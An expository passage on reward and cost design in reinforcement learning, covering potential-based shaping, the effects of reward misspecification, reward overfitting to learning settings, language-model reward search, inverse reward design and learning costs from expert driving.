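In terms of costs, the designer chooses a function $\Phi$, called a potential, that assigns a number to every situation. It might be her estimate of the cost still to come. When the robot goes from situation $s_t$ to $s_{t+1}$ at a true cost of $c_t$, she charges it

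$$c'_t = c_t + \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, or 1 if later costs count in full. Over a trip of $T$ steps, the discounted total is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t c'_t = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t c_t + \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The potentials between the first and the last each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. If she sets the potential to zero at the end of the trip, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. This term depends on where the robot starts, which no policy can affect, so every policy's expected cost shifts by the same amount and the best policy doesn't change. The lecture notes *Reward Shaping* point out that a nearly optimal policy also stays just as close to optimal, and they trace an early version of the result to Porteus in 1975.

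This fixes the problem with the robot in Knox's slides, which earned points by stepping back and forth. If $\Phi$ is the distance to the goal and $\gamma$ is 1, a step towards the goal reduces the cost by 1 and a step away adds 1, so stepping back and forth gains nothing. Sorg recalls that a simulated bicycle similarly went in circles because it got a bonus for heading towards its destination but no penalty for heading away.

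Ng and colleagues also prove that adding a reward of any other form can lead to a worse policy in some environments. A designer who knows more about the environment has more freedom to change the reward. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends their theorem to all reward changes that preserve optimal policies.

A potential can still help a bounded agent. If a planner looks only two steps ahead, the sum stops there and $\Phi(s_2)$ doesn't cancel, so that term adds an estimate of later costs to each plan. For the robot behind the ten-second walker, waiting two seconds costs 2, and it must still overtake, which costs another 3. Overtaking now costs only 3, so the robot does that. If the walker is about to turn off after two seconds, waiting costs 2 in total, so the robot waits. It chooses correctly in both cases with a two-second plan and the true cost of delay.

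A good potential is hard to find. This one requires knowing when the walker will turn off. A perfect potential equals the lowest possible future cost from every situation, and a designer who knew that would already have solved the problem. In practice she has to estimate or learn it. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that some common learning algorithms make the same updates whether they receive a shaping reward or start with the potential built into their value estimates. Those initial estimates are one of the places where Sutton and Barto would put such knowledge.

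Jain and colleagues tested a learned estimate of later costs in the scenario with a slow car ahead. The estimate reduced the total cost by 60% when combined with the true costs and by 80% when combined with the altered costs, while the altered costs alone had reduced it by 86%. If these percentages share a baseline, the experiment favours altering the costs and gives no reason to add the estimate, although the researchers take the 80% reduction as evidence that the two methods complement each other.

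For some agents, potential-based shaping does nothing. The bird in the dark room can plan any distance ahead, but its model is faulty. The potentials in its plans cancel whatever probabilities the model uses, so it would make the same bad plan with shaping as without it. The forgetful bird has the same problem. In both cases, the reward that helped changed what the bird was trying to do. Sorg's thesis confirms more generally that, for some agents, the best shaping reward is not the best reward. According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, most successful uses of reinforcement learning in robotics have relied on simpler shaping rewards that can change the best policy.

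A designer in this position can try to remove the agent's limitation. The forgetful bird would have benefited more from keeping track of where it had looked than it did from any reward, since an agent that could do so ate about 50% more worms. If she can't remove the limitation, she can keep two separately named functions, one for guiding the agent and one for judging it. Sorg recommends this separation, and Knox and colleagues found it missing from the self-driving papers that used shaping.

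### After an upgrade

Suppose half the walkers that the delivery robot meets are in its way for ten seconds, and the other half turn off after two seconds. The company replaces the robot's computer, so the robot can now plan ten seconds ahead. The table shows the average cost per walker, measured by the designer's original costs.

| | Plans two seconds ahead | Plans ten seconds ahead |
|---|---|---|
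| True costs | 6 | 2.5 |
| Cost of delay doubled | 3 | 3 |
| True costs with a perfect potential | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Doubling the cost of delay halves the total for the old robot. With the doubled cost, the new robot gets no benefit from its longer plans, because it overtakes people who are about to turn off anyway. A designer who looked only at the second row would conclude that the new computer wasn't worth buying.

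Making an agent more capable can also make its behaviour worse. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents on nine proxy rewards in simulations of traffic, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and a video game. They made the agents more capable in several ways, mainly by enlarging their neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000. For five of the nine proxies, pursuing the proxy lowered the true reward. In four of those five, the true reward fell suddenly when the agents switched to a different kind of policy.

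In one traffic simulation, the true objective was short journeys and the proxy was a high average speed. Smaller networks let their car join the motorway, which slowed the other traffic a little. Larger networks kept the car stopped on the slip road. This raised the average speed because the many cars on the motorway didn't have to slow down, but the people in the stopped car made no progress. Someone who had tested only the smaller networks would have had good reason to think average speed was a safe substitute for journey time. Checking how well the two rewards agreed would not have been enough, since Pan and colleagues found that most of their proxies correlated strongly and positively with the true reward.

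The researchers misspecified their proxies on purpose. They did not search for the reward that best helps a weak agent, so the study is only indirect evidence about tuned rewards. Four of the proxies did no such harm. When the researchers rewarded a plane in the video game for surviving while shooting as little as possible, larger networks generally flew better and scored more points in the actual game.

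The scores of GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in Lei and colleagues' test suggest that not every new system is closer to the unbounded ideal. The designer can't tell from a system's age or general ability whether it still needs the old guidance, different guidance or none. She has to run the new system each way and compare the results, using the true costs that she wrote down before she started adjusting them.

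## What happens when people tune rewards by trial and error?

Most designers write down a reward, train a system with it, watch what the system does, change the numbers and train again. Few search for a reward as systematically as Sorg or Jain and their colleagues did. When Booth and colleagues asked 24 experts how they had designed their latest reward function, 92% said they had used trial and error. All eight driving teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had also used it, adjusting a weighted sum by hand until they were satisfied with how the car drove.

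Knox and colleagues suspected that rewards tuned by trial and error would suit the system they were tuned on and might fail elsewhere. For example, a designer who judges each version of a reward after a short training run will probably use the final version in a longer one. The team knew of no research on the consequences, which several of its members later studied with Booth.

### A hungry and thirsty agent

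Their test environment, Hungry Thirsty, is a small grid with internal walls, food in one corner and water in another. In each of 200 steps, the agent moves to a neighbouring square, eats or drinks. It is hungry unless it has just eaten. It can eat only at the food, and only when it isn't thirsty. At every step it has a one-in-ten chance of becoming thirsty, and it stays thirsty until it drinks at the water. The task metric, which stands in for the true objective, is the number of steps on which the agent isn't hungry. A good agent eats until it gets thirsty, goes for a drink and returns to the food.

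A reward function for this task consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. The task metric is one such function, which gives 1 for each step without hunger and 0 for the rest. A designer might still add a reward for not being thirsty, to lead the agent to the water.

Booth and colleagues define reward overfitting by comparing two reward functions. Call an algorithm, its settings and an environment a learning context, and write $M(r,D)$ for the average task metric that agents achieve when they learn from reward $r$ in the contexts $D$. A reward $r_1$ is overfit to the contexts $D_1$ if there is another reward $r_2$ for which

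$$M(r_1,D_1) > M(r_2,D_1) \quad\text{but}\quad M(r_1,D) < M(r_2,D)$$

where $D$ is a wider range of contexts. A designer who tested only in $D_1$ would choose $r_1$, although $r_2$ is better overall. This does no harm if she never leaves $D_1$, but few companies keep the same algorithm and settings for long.

### Rankings that don't carry over

The researchers gave each of the four numbers one of nine values between −1 and 1. They removed some functions that obviously reward the agent for staying at the water, which left 5,196. They trained ten agents on each function with a simple algorithm called Q-learning, and ranked the functions by the task metric summed over 2,000 episodes of training. They then ranked the functions again after changing either the discount factor, which determines how much the agent values later rewards, or the learning rate, which determines how far each new experience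 shifts its estimates.

They compared two rankings using Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs of reward functions that the rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A tau of 1 means the rankings are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Change of setting | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the same order (roughly) |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 | 0.07 | 54% |
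| Discount factor from 0.99 to 0.5 | 0.04 | 52% |
| Discount factor from 0.8 to 0.5 | 0.12 | 56% |
| Learning rate from 0.25 to 0.05 | 0.11 | 56% |

Knowing which of two reward functions worked better at one learning rate was only slightly better than a coin toss for predicting which worked better at the other. Some individual functions performed very differently under different settings. One gives 0.1 when the agent is neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. Over 1,000 further runs with this function, agents with a discount factor of 0.8 went without hunger for about 47 steps in an average episode, and agents with a discount factor of 0.99 for about 6.

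The results for the discount factor probably overstate the problem. With a factor of 0.99, a reward ten steps away keeps 90% of its value, and with 0.5 it keeps 0.1%. An agent with the lower factor gives distant food almost no weight, so it has a different objective and may well need a different reward. This objection doesn't apply to the learning rate, which affects only how the agent learns. Chance will also have lowered all four correlations, because ten runs are not many for distinguishing thousands of similar functions.

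With a discount factor of 0.99, the best of the 5,196 functions gave −0.05 for every hungry step and 0.5 for every step without hunger, whether or not the agent was thirsty. Since every episode has 200 steps, this function is the task metric on a different scale, and it ranks policies exactly as rewards of 0 and 1 would. With a discount factor of 0.5, the best function did add guidance, giving −1 for hunger, 0 for being fed but thirsty, and 1 for neither.

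A smaller test compared Q-learning with three algorithms that use neural networks (PPO, A2C and DDQN) on 107 reward functions written by people. The rankings of the functions under PPO and A2C were weakly correlated, with a tau of 0.25, and the task metric itself was the best reward function for both. For the other five pairs of algorithms, tau was between −0.08 and 0.13. With one of the functions, DDQN agents averaged 232,055 steps without hunger over 5,000 episodes, while A2C agents averaged 107. A repeat with 30 runs gave averages of about 139,000 and 15,000. The gap was still large, although it had shrunk, as usually happens when the most extreme of many cases is retested.

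This is a problem for research as well as design. If a team tunes a reward with its own algorithm and then uses that reward to compare the algorithm with another, the comparison favours the team's algorithm. And if agents do worse after the team removes a component of the algorithm, the component may be useful, or the team may just have tuned the reward to work with it.

### Thirty practitioners

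The 107 functions came from a study of 30 people with experience in reinforcement learning, most of them graduate students at American universities. They had an hour to train the best agent they could, and they chose the reward function, the algorithm and its settings. They tried about four reward functions each. The ten best would earn a $10 bonus. Any of the available algorithms could learn from the task metric, so nobody needed to add guidance, but 97% of participants did.

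Booth and colleagues then computed the best policy for every submitted function and scored it on the task metric. Of the 30 functions, 25 led to the right behaviour when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 did when they were in opposite corners. The other 16 participants (53%) had submitted a reward function that would lead even a perfect learner to do the wrong thing in some layouts, although the instructions asked for one that worked in all of them.

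Overfitting was common too. Of the 22 people who tried several reward functions and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts, 15 overfitted. In the researchers' later tests, DDQN agents averaged 1,031 steps without hunger using the function one of these people submitted, and 138,092 using another function the same person had tried.

The figure of 15 is less reliable than the 53%. The researchers trained new agents with three standard algorithms instead of the participants' own algorithms and settings. They counted a submitted reward as overfitted if an earlier attempt beat it by at least four steps per episode with any of the three. The formal definition also requires the submitted reward to do better than the earlier one in the context where its designer tuned it. The test doesn't check this, so some of the 15 may simply have chosen a worse reward.

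### Judging each state by itself

Participants explained their decisions aloud as they worked, and 83% set the rewards according to how good it was to be in each state. One reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best (1), being both was worst (−1), and avoiding thirst was better than avoiding hunger, so they gave 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty and −0.35 for being thirsty but not hungry. But the agent's rewards add up over time, and its best policy under this reward function is to stay at the water and keep drinking.

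A rough calculation shows why. Suppose the food is nine steps from the water, the longest distance in the smaller of the study's two grids. Drinking earns 0.3 at every step. If the agent walks to the food and doesn't get thirsty on the way, it earns 0.3 for each of nine steps, then 1 for each of about ten steps of eating, and then −1 for each of nine steps back. The total is 3.7 over 28 steps, or about 0.13 per step. Staying at the water without ever eating earns more than twice as much per step. The agent would also get thirsty before reaching the food on about 61% of trips.

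Only about 30% of participants mentioned that rewards accumulate, and noticing it didn't always help. One participant warned that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was "not the way to go", because the agent would collect it at the water instead of looking for food, but submitted a function that gives 0.5 for that state. When the food is far away, the best policy under this function is to stay hungry at the water. Booth and colleagues consider the failure to account for accumulation the main cause of the invalid rewards. Knox's example of the crashing car that outscores a parked one contains the same mistake.

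All of these results come from one simple grid. The researchers could say that a reward was wrong because they knew the task metric exactly, but in many real tasks people would disagree about the metric. Like Sorg, they advise defining the reward twice, once as a statement of the problem and once as a setting of the learning algorithm.

### Checking rewards before training

If people go wrong because they don't add up their rewards, a tool that does the addition should help. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, tested one. An expert watches pairs of recorded runs and says which run in each pair is better. A program then totals the rewards for each run and checks whether the reward function prefers the same one. If $P$ pairs agree and $Q$ disagree, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient is

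$$\frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}$$

where $X_0$ counts the pairs that only the reward function ties and $Y_0$ those that only the expert ties. This is Kendall's tau again, in the version that allows for ties. With no ties, a reward function that agrees with the expert on 124 of 148 pairs scores $(124-24)/148$, or about 0.68. Nobody has to train an agent to compute it.

In the study, 11 practitioners tuned the eight weights in the reward function of Lunar Lander, a game in which a spacecraft must land between two flags. They all saw 15 pairs of video clips, an expert's preference for each pair, and the total reward their current weights gave each clip. Six of them also saw the coefficient. The researchers then trained landers on each person's final weights and tested them on 125 landings.

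Landers succeeded 63% of the time with weights from the group that saw the coefficient, compared with 20% for weights from the other group. The first group also rated its workload about 30% lower, although it still made 44 adjustments on average, compared with the other group's 50.

With so few people, the averages hide large differences between participants. Four of the five participants without the coefficient chose weights that never produced a successful landing, and the fifth chose weights that worked 99% of the time. Among the six with the coefficient, three chose weights that worked at least 99% of the time, and the others' success rates were 60%, 17% and zero. A high coefficient did not guarantee successful landings. One participant's weights scored 0.68 and never worked, while another's scored 0.62 and always worked. These two participants chose identical weights for approaching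 the pad, touching the ground with a leg, crashing and landing safely, and differed only on speed, tilt and engine use.

No participant saw a lander that had learned from their weights, so this experiment doesn't compare the coefficient with ordinary trial and error. Both groups were trying to match someone's judgments about outcomes, which is closer to specifying than to tuning. A designer who never runs the learning algorithm can't fit her reward to its quirks, but her reward may be hard to learn from. The researchers trained every lander with the same algorithm, so it is unknown whether the better weights would also work with others.

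Muslimani and colleagues also had a program choose the weights. The coefficient counts pairs, so, like 0-1 loss, it usually doesn't change when a weight changes slightly. So they replaced the count with a smooth function of the difference between the two totals, which a program can improve step by step. Using the expert's 148 judgments, the program found weights that gave landers a 70% success rate, about the same as the weights chosen by people who had seen the coefficient. The game's built-in reward function achieved 100%.

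### Would goals be easier?

*Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025) tested whether people who are not AI experts make fewer mistakes when they don't have to choose numbers. Participants watched videos of a robot carrying a suitcase, an arm stacking blocks and a self-driving car fetching a passenger, then tried to write an objective that would produce what they had seen. They stated goals by listing the facts that should be true at the end, and rewards by filling in a table of points for taking an action while some fact was true, such as 50 points for ending the task while holding the suitcase.

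| Version of the study | Correct goals | Correct rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Main study (15 people) | 18% | 47% |
| Videos highlight facts that stop being true (5 people) | 73% | 67% |
| Points for facts alone, suitcase task only (15 people) | 67% | 67% |

The researchers had expected people to do better with goals than with rewards. In the main study, people's most common mistake was to list facts that were true only partway through the task, such as "the robot is holding the suitcase" when the robot puts it down before the end. A reward table can include such intermediate steps more easily. Once the videos showed which facts had stopped being true, the difference between goals and rewards almost disappeared. People were also about equally good at predicting behaviour from a goal (93% correct) and from a reward (91%). They still preferred goals, which took them 82 seconds to write on average,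 compared with 149 for rewards.

Rani and colleagues' results don't show that ordinary people write better rewards than the experts in the Hungry Thirsty study. Their tasks had no element of chance, and the agent couldn't get stuck in a loop, so neglecting how rewards accumulate was much less likely to cause trouble. Their standard was also lenient. A reward counted as correct if the behaviour in the video was one of its best policies, even if others were equally good, so a table full of zeros would be correct. About 9% of the reward tables were correct but made other behaviour equally good. The study does suggest that people can use numbers to describe a simple task, and that the difficulty comes from what a learner does with those numbers over many steps.

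### Letting a language model do the tuning

Trial and error takes a lot of time, and *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) automates it with a language model. The model receives a description of the task and the simulator's code, and generates several reward functions as short programs. Another program trains a policy with each reward function and scores the policies with a fitness function, which measures success at the task. The model then receives the best reward's score and a summary of how that reward's parts changed during training, and generates a new batch. After several rounds, the loop returns the highest-scoring reward.

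Ma and colleagues used a large language model to propose reward functions for 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot. These rewards beat human-designed ones on 24 of the tasks, according to the *Tutorial on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Wireless Networks* (2025). This is the optimal reward problem of Singh and colleagues with a better way of proposing candidates. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) points out that the fitness function, which scores the candidates, still depends on an existing measure of performance.

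Many successors followed, and *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compared six published methods on simulated robot tasks. The same language model, Claude Opus 5, wrote every reward, and all but one of the methods had nearly the same amount of training. REvolve (2025) performed best. It keeps several groups of rewards and creates new ones by altering or combining the more successful members, whereas Eureka keeps only the best reward from each round.

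A new method from the same comparison, ERA-S, did better still. It has the language model describe the idea behind a reward as well as write the code, and it starts training from the best policy so far. It keeps the version of each policy that earned the most reward during training, and replaces the current best reward only when a new one beats it. The researchers found that simple measures like these helped most reliably. They tested 30 design choices, drawn from earlier methods and their own ideas, and only four clearly improved results.

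### Would the tests reveal overfitting?

The benchmark scores would not reveal whether a reward was overfitted to one learning algorithm. Within each benchmark, every reward trains policies with the same algorithm, settings and number of steps, and the policy that comes out of the search is the one scored. A reward that worked only with that algorithm would score as well as one that worked with all of them. Fixing the algorithm makes the comparison between search methods fair, but the benchmarks don't train new agents on the finished reward with a different algorithm or learning rate, as Booth and colleagues did. In *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026), a smaller version of Eureka that uses GPT-6 Astra also fixes the learning algorithm's settings before the search for rewards begins.

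The researchers did check for another kind of overfitting. They excluded the few tasks they had used to develop their new methods, and those methods still came out ahead. This shows that the search procedure can write new rewards that work for new tasks, but not that any one of those rewards would work for a new learner.

There are reasons to suspect that some of these rewards wouldn't work with other learners. On two of the four benchmarks, the researchers deliberately chose a modest learner, because a stronger one solves several of the tasks with almost any reasonable reward. Some of the search's gains must therefore come from compensating for a weak learner. Four of the methods also failed to move their rewards consistently towards the reference reward, the hidden function that comes with each task. On one benchmark, the distance to the reference fell significantly in only 1 of 40 combinations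 of method and task and rose in 10. Rewards closer to the reference didn't train better policies on average. None of this proves overfitting, since a reward can differ from the reference and still work with many learners.

Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *RHyVE*, which tests whether the best reward changes during training. They copied a partly trained agent several times, trained each copy briefly with a different reward, and compared the results. Early comparisons were unreliable, and the best reward could change as the agent improved. On a task with a robot arm and a cabinet, agents that began with a guiding reward and soon switched to one closer to the task finished with an average success score of 0.16, compared with 0.02 for agents that used the second reward from the start. Each average comes from only eight runs, which varied a lot, but the results support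 Knox's worry that a reward that does best in a short trial may be the wrong one for a long training run.

A proper test would train several different learners on each reward that a search has produced. This would take a lot of computation but would not be difficult to design. *RLDISCOVER* (2026) describes a similar test for programs that modify the learning algorithm. The researchers developed each program on one task and tried it on eight others. One program improved results on seven of the eight, and another on only two.

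Even that test would miss mistakes in the score itself. For *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two researchers watched policies for a simulated humanoid that had to walk or crawl. Nine had earned more than 75% of the reference reward, and all nine moved unnaturally. The researchers then wrote policies by hand that hopped backwards or rocked on the spot, and these earned about as much. In another task, a robot had to scratch a patient's itch. One policy scored well on the reference reward even though it pressed on the patient's arm at one point with more than 3,000 newtons of force, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain. The policy did poorly on the benchmark's separate reward for the patient's preferences, but the main score didn't include that reward. A different learning algorithm might have found the same policy, in which case the reward would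 have passed a test for overfitting.

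## When is observed behaviour a good reason to change the costs?

A robot's misbehaviour is worth investigating, but it is a reason to change the costs only if the costs are wrong. The costs may be right, and the fault may instead be a poor estimate of what is likely or a planner that missed a better action. Changing the costs then only hides the fault, as lowering the collision cost hid the detector's exaggeration. Trial and error goes wrong mainly because designers change the costs before they know why a robot misbehaved.

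### Why did the robot stop?

Knox and colleagues suggest a test for a system that has learned to do something undesirable. The designer takes a record of the bad behaviour, changes it as little as possible to remove the bad part, and adds up the rewards for both versions. If the bad version scores higher, the reward function probably encourages it. If the corrected version scores higher, the reward function already favours the better behaviour, so the designer should look for the fault elsewhere.

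Suppose customers complain that the braking robot stops for a certain kind of shadow. The corrected version is the same trip without the stop. One recording isn't enough for a fair comparison, because everyone can now see that the shadow wasn't a person. The designer needs to know how often shapes like that turn out to be pedestrians, which she can look up in the company's records, and what chance the detector gave at the time. With the original costs of 1 and 999, there are three possibilities:

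| How often such shapes are pedestrians | Detector's estimate | Cheaper action, given the records | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 in 10,000 | 20 in 10,000 | Drive on | Detector |
| 2 in 10,000 | 2 in 10,000 | Drive on | Planner |
| 20 in 10,000 | 20 in 10,000 | Brake | The costs, or the complaint |

The robot brakes in all three cases, so the designer can't tell them apart by watching it. When such shapes are pedestrians 2 times in 10,000, driving on has an expected cost of about 0.2 and braking about 1. Driving on is already the better choice under these costs, so changing them would be a mistake. At 20 in 10,000, driving on has an expected cost of about 2, so the robot is right to brake under these costs, even though 998 out of every 1,000 such stops are needless. The designer then has to decide whether she still believes that a collision is as bad as 999 needless stops, in which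 case the customers are wrong.

A system that learned its policy directly from rewards may not contain a separate estimate of the risk. She can still compare the two totals, but she will find it harder to tell a bad estimate from bad planning. Research teams often don't report even the totals. Knox and colleagues found reward shaping in eight of the self-driving papers they examined in detail, and only three of those eight reported how much reward the trained cars earned. Readers of the other five couldn't tell whether a car crashed because its reward function allowed crashes or because it failed to maximise its reward.

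### What may a designer change?

Knox and colleagues also object to trial and error on principle. A reward function is part of the statement of a problem, and a learning algorithm is a candidate solution. If a team changes the reward function until the algorithm does well, it hasn't solved the original problem.

A designer may make two kinds of revision after watching a system. She may tune a shaping reward that she has defined separately from the true reward, because shaping is part of the solution rather than the definition of the task. She may also correct the true reward if the behaviour has taught her something about the task, but only as far as her new understanding requires.

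The designer whose robot halted on a steep ramp learned that sudden stops can damage parcels. She can add a cost for damaged parcels and base it on what customers lose when one breaks. If she instead raises the new cost until the stops look gentle, she is tuning again.

This rule is hard to enforce because a designer can always say that she has learned something. A useful test is whether her reason for changing the costs would apply to a different machine. A broken parcel is equally bad whichever robot broke it, so a reason based on that damage applies to other robots too. If her reason is that the robot stops too often with this detector, it is specific to the detector and belongs in the notes on it.

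### Reading a tuned cost as evidence

New teams often inherit cost functions as lists of unexplained numbers. Taking the numbers literally is risky, but discarding them wastes whatever the first designer knew. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes treating them as evidence of what the designer wanted, which the robot should interpret in light of the situations she had in mind when she wrote them. Inverse reward design assumes that the designer is the one who makes mistakes, whereas Singh and colleagues had assumed that she knew her objective and that the agent had limited abilities.

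The main assumption is that a designer tends to choose a reward function that leads to good behaviour, by her own true standards, in the environment she designed it for. Write $\tilde w$ for the weights she wrote down, $\tilde M$ for that environment, and $w$ for a candidate set of true weights. Let $\tilde\phi$ be how much of each feature, such as dirt or grass, the robot meets on average when it follows $\tilde w$ in $\tilde M$. The probability that $w$ is the true reward is then

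$$P(w \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \propto \frac{\exp\left(\beta\, w^T \tilde\phi\right)}{\tilde Z(w)}\,P(w)$$

Here $P(w)$ is the probability of $w$ before taking her function into account, and $w^T\tilde\phi$ is how well the resulting behaviour scores if $w$ is true. $\beta$ is how good a designer the robot assumes she is. If it is zero, the robot treats her weights as if she had picked them at random. $\tilde Z(w)$ adds up the same exponential over all the reward functions she could have written. It stops a candidate $w$ from looking likely just because every possible behaviour would score well under it.

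In the paper's example, a designer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She doesn't think of lava, and there is none in the environment she uses. The robot meets no lava there whatever reward she writes, so the lava entry of $\tilde\phi$ is always zero, and the true weight on lava drops out of both the exponential and $\tilde Z(w)$. If the robot's initial beliefs about lava don't depend on its beliefs about dirt and grass, its beliefs about lava don't change. The robot can learn about dirt and grass from Alice's reward function, but it learns nothing from the zero weight she in effect gave lava.

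The robot still has to decide what to do when it meets lava. Suppose each square of dirt costs 1, a short route crosses four squares of dirt and one of lava, and a detour crosses eight squares of dirt. A robot that takes Alice's function literally calculates a cost of 4 for the short route and 8 for the detour, so it drives into the lava. A robot that assigns equal probability to lava costing −5, 0 or 5 does the same if it minimises expected cost, because the average is 0. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot plan for the worst of the plausible reward functions. The short route then costs 9, so the robot takes the detour.

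The robot would take the same detour around a square of gold, as the researchers acknowledge. Worst-case planning also depends on where each candidate reward function sets its zero. Adding a constant to every outcome under one candidate never changes which action has the lowest expected cost, but it can change which action has the best worst case, so the researchers had to choose a reference point. Comparing each route with a typical one from the design environment worked best. A robot that minimised expected cost would need no reference point, and it would still avoid the lava if its initial beliefs gave enough weight to disasters. For example, if there is a one-in-twenty chance that unknown ground costs 100, the short route has an expected cost of 9.

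The researchers tested the method on randomly generated maps. The design maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and 5% of each test map was lava. When the robot had a separate indicator for each type of ground, it reliably avoided lava. In another version, two sensors had always given matching readings during design, but one read lava as grass and the other read it as the target. The robot preferred the real target, where both readings matched.

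In two harder versions, the robot had no indicator for lava. When Alice's reward function was a weighted sum of 50 raw sensor readings, the results were about as good as before. When a classifier first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target, all the methods did worse, partly because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target. In all these tests, the researchers chose the reward functions themselves, some at random, instead of having people design them, so the results show what a robot can infer from a designer who fits the assumptions.

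The same reasoning could recover the original collision cost from the tuned one. With the exaggerating detector, the tuned cost of 99 leads to the best policy for a true cost of 999, so the inferred cost should be close to 999. This works only if the inference accounts for the detector's exaggeration. If it assumes an accurate detector, the inferred cost will be close to 99.

Later work uses uncertainty about the true reward in other ways. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) replaces open-ended tuning with a series of questions in which the designer compares reward functions. A program picks the questions that should reveal most about the true reward. This did substantially better in new environments than the original inverse reward design. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains a policy against a set of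 plausible rewards, defined as those sufficiently correlated with the true one.

### One cost function for each place

A designer usually looks for a single cost function that works in all her test environments. Fixing the behaviour in one of them often breaks it in another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let her write a different function for each environment and then combine them. If $\tilde w_i$ is the function she wrote for environment $\tilde M_i$, the formula for $N$ environments is

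$$P(w \mid \tilde w_{1:N}, \tilde M_{1:N}) \propto P(w)\prod_{i=1}^{N} P(\tilde w_i \mid w, \tilde M_i)$$

Suppose the designer of the braking robot sets the cost of a collision at 999 for the business park, where people walk alone, and at 4,995 outside the nursery school, where children walk in groups of five. Neither figure is right as a cost per collision in both places. A cost of 999 per person hit explains both figures, so it is the most probable true cost, as long as it is among the candidates.

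Ratner and colleagues tested this with members of the public recruited online. Thirty people set weights for a robot crossing a grid with several kinds of terrain, and 60 set weights for a robot arm that had to keep its distance from a person, a vase and a table. Everyone used both methods. On average, writing separate functions took 51.4% less time than writing a single one, and participants rated it 84.6% higher for ease of use. Separate functions also led to 69.8% less regret (the shortfall from the best possible result) in new environments.

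Part of that gain could have come from the inference rather than from splitting up the task, so the researchers also applied the inference to the single functions. This helped on the grid, but the separate functions still led to significantly less regret in both studies.

In three further experiments on grids, the advantage was smaller, with 25.7% less time and 43.6% less regret. Separate functions helped most when each environment contained three or four of the five types of terrain. With only two types, the trade-offs were already easy, and with all five, each environment was as complicated as the whole problem. The time saving was clear with five environments but not with three, seven or nine.

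Participants always saw the route they were supposed to produce. The study therefore shows that people find it easier to turn a known behaviour into numbers when they work on one place at a time. It doesn't test whether they can work out which behaviour they want. A designer who is wrong about that will write several wrong functions instead of one.

### Driving instead of choosing numbers

Crusher was a large off-road vehicle that drove itself across ditches, boulders and dense vegetation. Its perception system described the terrain, a cost function turned each description into a number, and a planner looked for the route with the lowest total cost. In *Learning from Demonstration for Autonomous Navigation in Complex Unstructured Terrain*, Silver, Bagnell and Stentz (2010) report that engineers tuned the cost function by hand for more than three years. They made 145 changes to its structure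 and more than 300 to its parameters, which took hundreds of hours. When the vehicle drove over something it should have avoided, they often couldn't tell whether perception, planning or the costs had caused the mistake.

The alternative was to have an expert drive the vehicle or draw routes on a map, and have a program work out the costs from those routes. The program compares the expert's route with the planner's, raises the cost of terrain that only the planner's route crosses, and lowers the cost of terrain that only the expert's route crosses. It repeats this until the planner's routes resemble the expert's.

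The researchers first tried this with maps made from satellite images. They measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how far the planned routes departed from expert routes that the program had not been trained on. At a large site, the learned costs gave 23% less error than hand-tuned ones. In a timed test at a smaller site, drawing example routes took 12 minutes and gave an error of 0.43. The manual method took an hour (40 minutes to label types of terrain and 20 to tune their costs) and gave an error of 0.56.

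They then replaced the costs for the vehicle's own sensors. A few hours of an expert's time, including about three kilometres of driving, produced a cost function that performed slightly better than the one tuned over three years. The vehicle drove a little faster and turned less, with no significant difference in how often the safety operator had to stop it.

One of the learned cost functions made Crusher less safe. Crusher had a long-range planner that ignored the limits on how the vehicle could move, and a short-range planner that respected them. When the researchers learned the costs with the long-range planner and used them with the short-range one, the number of safety stops doubled, from about 8 in 295 trials to about 16. The expert had driven just as well, so the increase came from using the costs with a planner they didn't suit.

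Silver and colleagues' method is therefore a form of automated tuning. It selects costs that reproduce the expert's behaviour with a particular perception system and planner. Its advantage over hand-tuning is that it keeps a record of the expert's judgments separate from the costs. The researchers saved the raw sensor data from every demonstration, so whenever they changed the perception system, they could learn new costs from the same driving. An engineer who has tuned by hand for three years has only the final costs, which are out of date as soon as someone changes the planner.

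### When the judgment gives way

The expert's driving could also be flawed. If an expert drives into a dead end and turns round, that doesn't show that dead ends are desirable. Silver and colleagues used a program to look for moments that were inconsistent with the rest of the same drive. In one experiment, the program removed about 10% of the moments in a single drive, and the costs learned from the rest predicted unseen driving slightly better.

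Reflective equilibrium is a philosophical method of revising judgments and principles in light of each other. Nelson Goodman proposed the method in the 1950s as a way to justify rules of inference, and John Rawls later applied it to justice and gave it its name. People start with judgments about particular cases and look for principles that explain them. When a judgment and a principle conflict, they revise whichever seems less secure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, they have reached equilibrium when they no longer feel inclined to change anything.

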